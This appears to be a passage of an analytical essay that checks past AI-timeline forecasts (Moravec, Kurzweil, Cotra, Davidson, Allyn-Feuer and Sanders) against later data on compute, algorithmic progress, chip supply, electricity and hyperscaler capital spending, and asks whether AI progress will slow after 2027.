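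Moravec foresaw part of this. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, to do the learning and pass the results on as copies. But he did not expect anyone to pay for a human-level machine until its hardware was cheap. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Developers have since used far more expensive hardware, because one trained model can serve millions of customers. The hardware behind GPT-4 would have cost $800 million to buy.

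In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's argument that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Hanson asked which researchers he meant. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, one could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. Frontier AI has since moved some way in that direction, with a few companies training the leading models on enormous clusters.

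These higher budgets more than made up for Kurzweil's error about prices. His 2029 date may still prove right, but that would not vindicate his reasoning, because the leading models run in data centres and were trained on text and other data rather than brain scans.

### Where the biological anchors went wrong

Cotra's forecast was more accurate about what would drive progress. She expected larger training runs to drive it and companies to spend far more on them. But according to Astral Codex Ten, her 2053 date is no longer plausible, and most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In 2022, Cotra moved her date to 2040.

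A 2025 review by John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's model, and in a 2023 version by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Davidson's version added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and its median date was 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their assumptions about spending and chip prices were close. However, they did not account for training runs getting longer, and they assumed that methods would improve by 30 per cent a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure was threefold.

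The underestimate of algorithmic progress mattered most. With 30 per cent algorithmic progress, total growth of 3.6-fold implies that actual training compute grows 2.8-fold. Changing only the algorithmic figure to threefold raises the total to 8.3-fold, which accounts for about three-quarters of the error in the total on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, because it seemed harder to improve methods for a system nobody had built than for a fixed test. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

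The anchors, her most criticised assumptions, caused less error. The highest and lowest estimates largely offset each other, whether through good judgement or luck, so the average was close to the anchor that Astral Codex Ten finds most plausible, a human brain that plans over hours or days. Removing the other anchors barely changes the result.

A blogger known as Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and remarked in passing that its algorithmic forecast rested on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values where it should have used ranges. As a result, Cotra gave less than a 10 per cent chance to the early dates that many forecasters now expect.

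With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030. But this is another forecast, and nobody can yet say whether it is more accurate than the original. Suppose human-level AI needed 10^12 times as much effective compute as was available in 2020. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, human-level AI would arrive in 2036 if methods improve 1.57-fold a year, in 2032 if they improve threefold, and in 2028 if they improve tenfold. Published estimates include all three rates.

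Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model that draws on Moravec and Cotra, calculates spending on compute instead of assuming it follows a fixed trend. In the model, effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do, automation raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more compute. The model still represents algorithmic progress as a single number, which its documentation lists as a limitation.

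### A sceptical forecast from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used hardware trends to argue for much later dates. They were forecasting AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten necessary conditions, estimated the chance of each one given the earlier ones, and multiplied:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004.

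The lowest figure, 16 per cent, is the chance that the computing needed to replace one worker will cost less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $25 an hour rents about 1.25 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 8,000 to 80,000 times less than their estimate for the brain. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years, so AI would remain too expensive unless it needed much less computing than a brain.

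The forecast hundredfold gain in 15 years works out at 36 per cent a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for price-performance growth since 2023. At Epoch's central estimate of 49 per cent, the gain over 15 years would be 400-fold. Hardware has so far improved faster than forecast, but the data cover only three years and chipmakers may not keep up this pace, so the forecast could still prove right.

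Correcting the hardware premise does not change Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conclusion much. Even if cheap enough computing were certain, the product of their ten probabilities would rise only from 0.4 to 2.5 per cent. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, but they maintain that every condition is necessary.

Their estimate of the brain's computing power is a bigger problem. It is at least a million times Moravec's, a gap that would take about 35 years to close if hardware improved by 49 per cent a year. The 30-billion-parameter model described above runs on less than a ten-millionth of their estimate. That model cannot do most human jobs, but models of this kind can already write and program, so some skilled work evidently needs far less computing power than they estimate for the brain.

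### Transistors

Engineers have often predicted that chips would stop improving. Moravec recalls articles from the mid-1970s with warnings that light could not draw much finer lines, that chips would overheat and that stray radiation would erase stored data. The finest details on a chip were then about 3 micrometres across. Another wave of warnings came in 1996. Each time, companies adopted solutions that research laboratories had already developed. But heat did eventually stop clock speeds from rising, so the warnings were not all wrong.

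In 2008 Kurzweil expected that Moore's law would end around 2019 and that chips with thousands of layers, carbon nanotubes or molecular circuits would take over. No such technology has replaced ordinary silicon processors. Koomey's data to 2025 show transistor counts still growing, but more slowly.

Physical limits are therefore more likely to slow the growth in AI compute gradually than to stop it. If price-performance stopped improving but spending kept rising at its recent pace, training compute would still grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). Transistor limits matter more over the long run, because companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets every year.

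### Chip factories

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030 if a company was willing to pay for it. Epoch expected electricity to become the first limit and chip manufacturing the second.

A run of that size would need the computing power of almost 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. One developer might get a fifth of the supply, so the world would need the equivalent of about 100 million. Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Silicon wafers were not in short supply, because H100s would use only about 5 per cent of the capacity of one advanced process at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

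Production has grown as forecast. The total computing power of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year. If each chip gets 36 to 62 per cent faster a year, the number of chips must grow by about 54 to 84 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 showed that the warning about memory was also right.

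Colossus 2, the largest data centre, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 43 times as much capacity. A single site could reach that by late 2030 if capacity grew 2.6-fold a year. The largest site's capacity has recently grown faster, doubling every seven months, but growth may slow. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Growing from Colossus 2's capacity to Hyperion's in 14 months would mean doubling about every 11 months. Even at that pace, the largest site would reach 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2030.

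Developers could also take a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Taking all of it would multiply their computing power by three to five, about as much as the compute used for training runs has recently grown each year. They could do this only once, and they would have to outbid companies that use the chips for other things.

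### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 study calculated the power needed for the 2030 run from Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 megawatts. The run would be about 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips would cut the power required by a factor of four, shorter number formats by two, and longer training by three:

27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts.

A single campus might have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, and a developer linking several sites could have 2 to 45 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a later Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion.

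The largest sites were approaching 1 gigawatt in November 2026. If the ten-month doubling time that Epoch AI measured holds, a site will reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029 and 9 gigawatts later that year.

This pace is demanding because the electricity system usually changes slowly. In the United States, a new transmission line typically takes about ten years, connecting a new power plant to the grid recently took five on average, and a large transformer can take two to arrive. Developers can avoid some of these delays by building gas-fired power plants beside their data centres, which takes less than two years.

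Cost is a smaller obstacle. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that paying for new gas-fired plants and their fuel would add about 20 per cent to the cost of the chips. That figure rises to about 40 per cent by 2030, because each new year's chips use more electricity per dollar spent on them. If price-performance doubles every two years and energy efficiency every three, after six years a dollar buys eight times as much computing. Each operation uses a quarter of the energy, so the total power needed doubles.

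The prediction that electricity would be the first limit looks doubtful so far, since the clearest shortages of 2026 were of memory and AI chips. Power could still become the main obstacle, because a site of several gigawatts is much harder to supply than any now operating.

### Money

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Since early 2023, capital spending had grown by about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 per cent. If these trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

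The date varied by company. Oracle had already passed the point and Amazon was reaching it. Alphabet and Meta would follow in 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. Using a different starting date for the trend moves the crossing date for the companies combined by up to a quarter in either direction. Epoch AI called the result a simple extrapolation that did not consider whether the new data centres would bring in more cash.

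Later results show the gap narrowing but do not confirm the crossing. The four companies other than Oracle still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to the third quarter of 2026, down 70 per cent. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow had dropped to $1.2 billion by the first quarter, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

Companies can continue past this point with outside funding. FactSet (2026) describes all five turning to borrowing, share sales and leasing, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. All five remain profitable, partly because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over several years.

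Outside money can cover the gap for only a limited time at these growth rates. If spending overtook cash flow when both were $800 billion a year, the companies would need about $380 billion from outside a year later and $1.1 trillion the year after that.

The size of the economy also limits investment in computing. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom. If it grew by 70 per cent a year while GDP grew by 5 per cent, it would pass 9 per cent of GDP in 2030. Investors would accept that only if AI had become one of the largest parts of the economy.

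### If spending stopped growing

Growth in training compute comes mostly from spending, so a company with a constant budget would have to rely on better chips. Training compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, and the table shows how long an increase of that size would take.

| Scenario | Growth in training compute per year | Time for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5-fold | 5.7 years |
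| Spending keeps rising, chips stop improving | 3.4-fold | 7.6 years |
| Spending stops rising, chips improve by 49% | 1.49-fold | 23 years |
| Spending stops rising, chips improve by 20% | 1.2-fold | 51 years |

The slowdown would be gradual, because companies that spend the same amount each year still add chips to those they already have. Suppose new capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year when spending levels off. If owners keep their old chips, total capacity grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, with growth then approaching 1.49-fold a year.

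Better methods would also continue to help. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, which is a little over half the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown might be greater, because researchers need compute to find and test new methods.

### Will AI progress slow after 2027?

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will probably grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. This agrees with the table, in which the same increase in compute takes four times as long on a constant budget.

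The post also describes two other obstacles. Developers will run short of natural text at about the same time, and reinforcement learning may mainly bring out abilities that a model acquired in its initial training. Epoch AI also expected a shortage of text in its 2024 study, estimating that the whole indexed web would support training runs of up to about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. It thought that images, video and AI-written text could raise this limit considerably.

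Financial analysts expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If the analysts are right, from 2028 the growth in new capacity will fall towards the rate at which hardware improves.

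Analysts' spending forecasts for 2029 may be unreliable, since even their forecast for the current year has changed substantially. According to The Next Web, the consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July. Companies do have a reason to keep building, because Epoch AI estimated in May that customers' use of tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

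Progress could also continue without such rapid growth in compute. In Davidson's version of Cotra's model, AI speeds up its own development, which makes the forecast date ten years earlier. Better methods also already account for much of the growth in effective compute. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", and if that is right, better methods could only partly replace it.

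The disagreement is over whether revenue can grow as fast as spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, and finds that they are growing fourfold a year. After two more years of that growth, they would reach $640 billion a year, more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft combined spent on all their capital projects in 2025.
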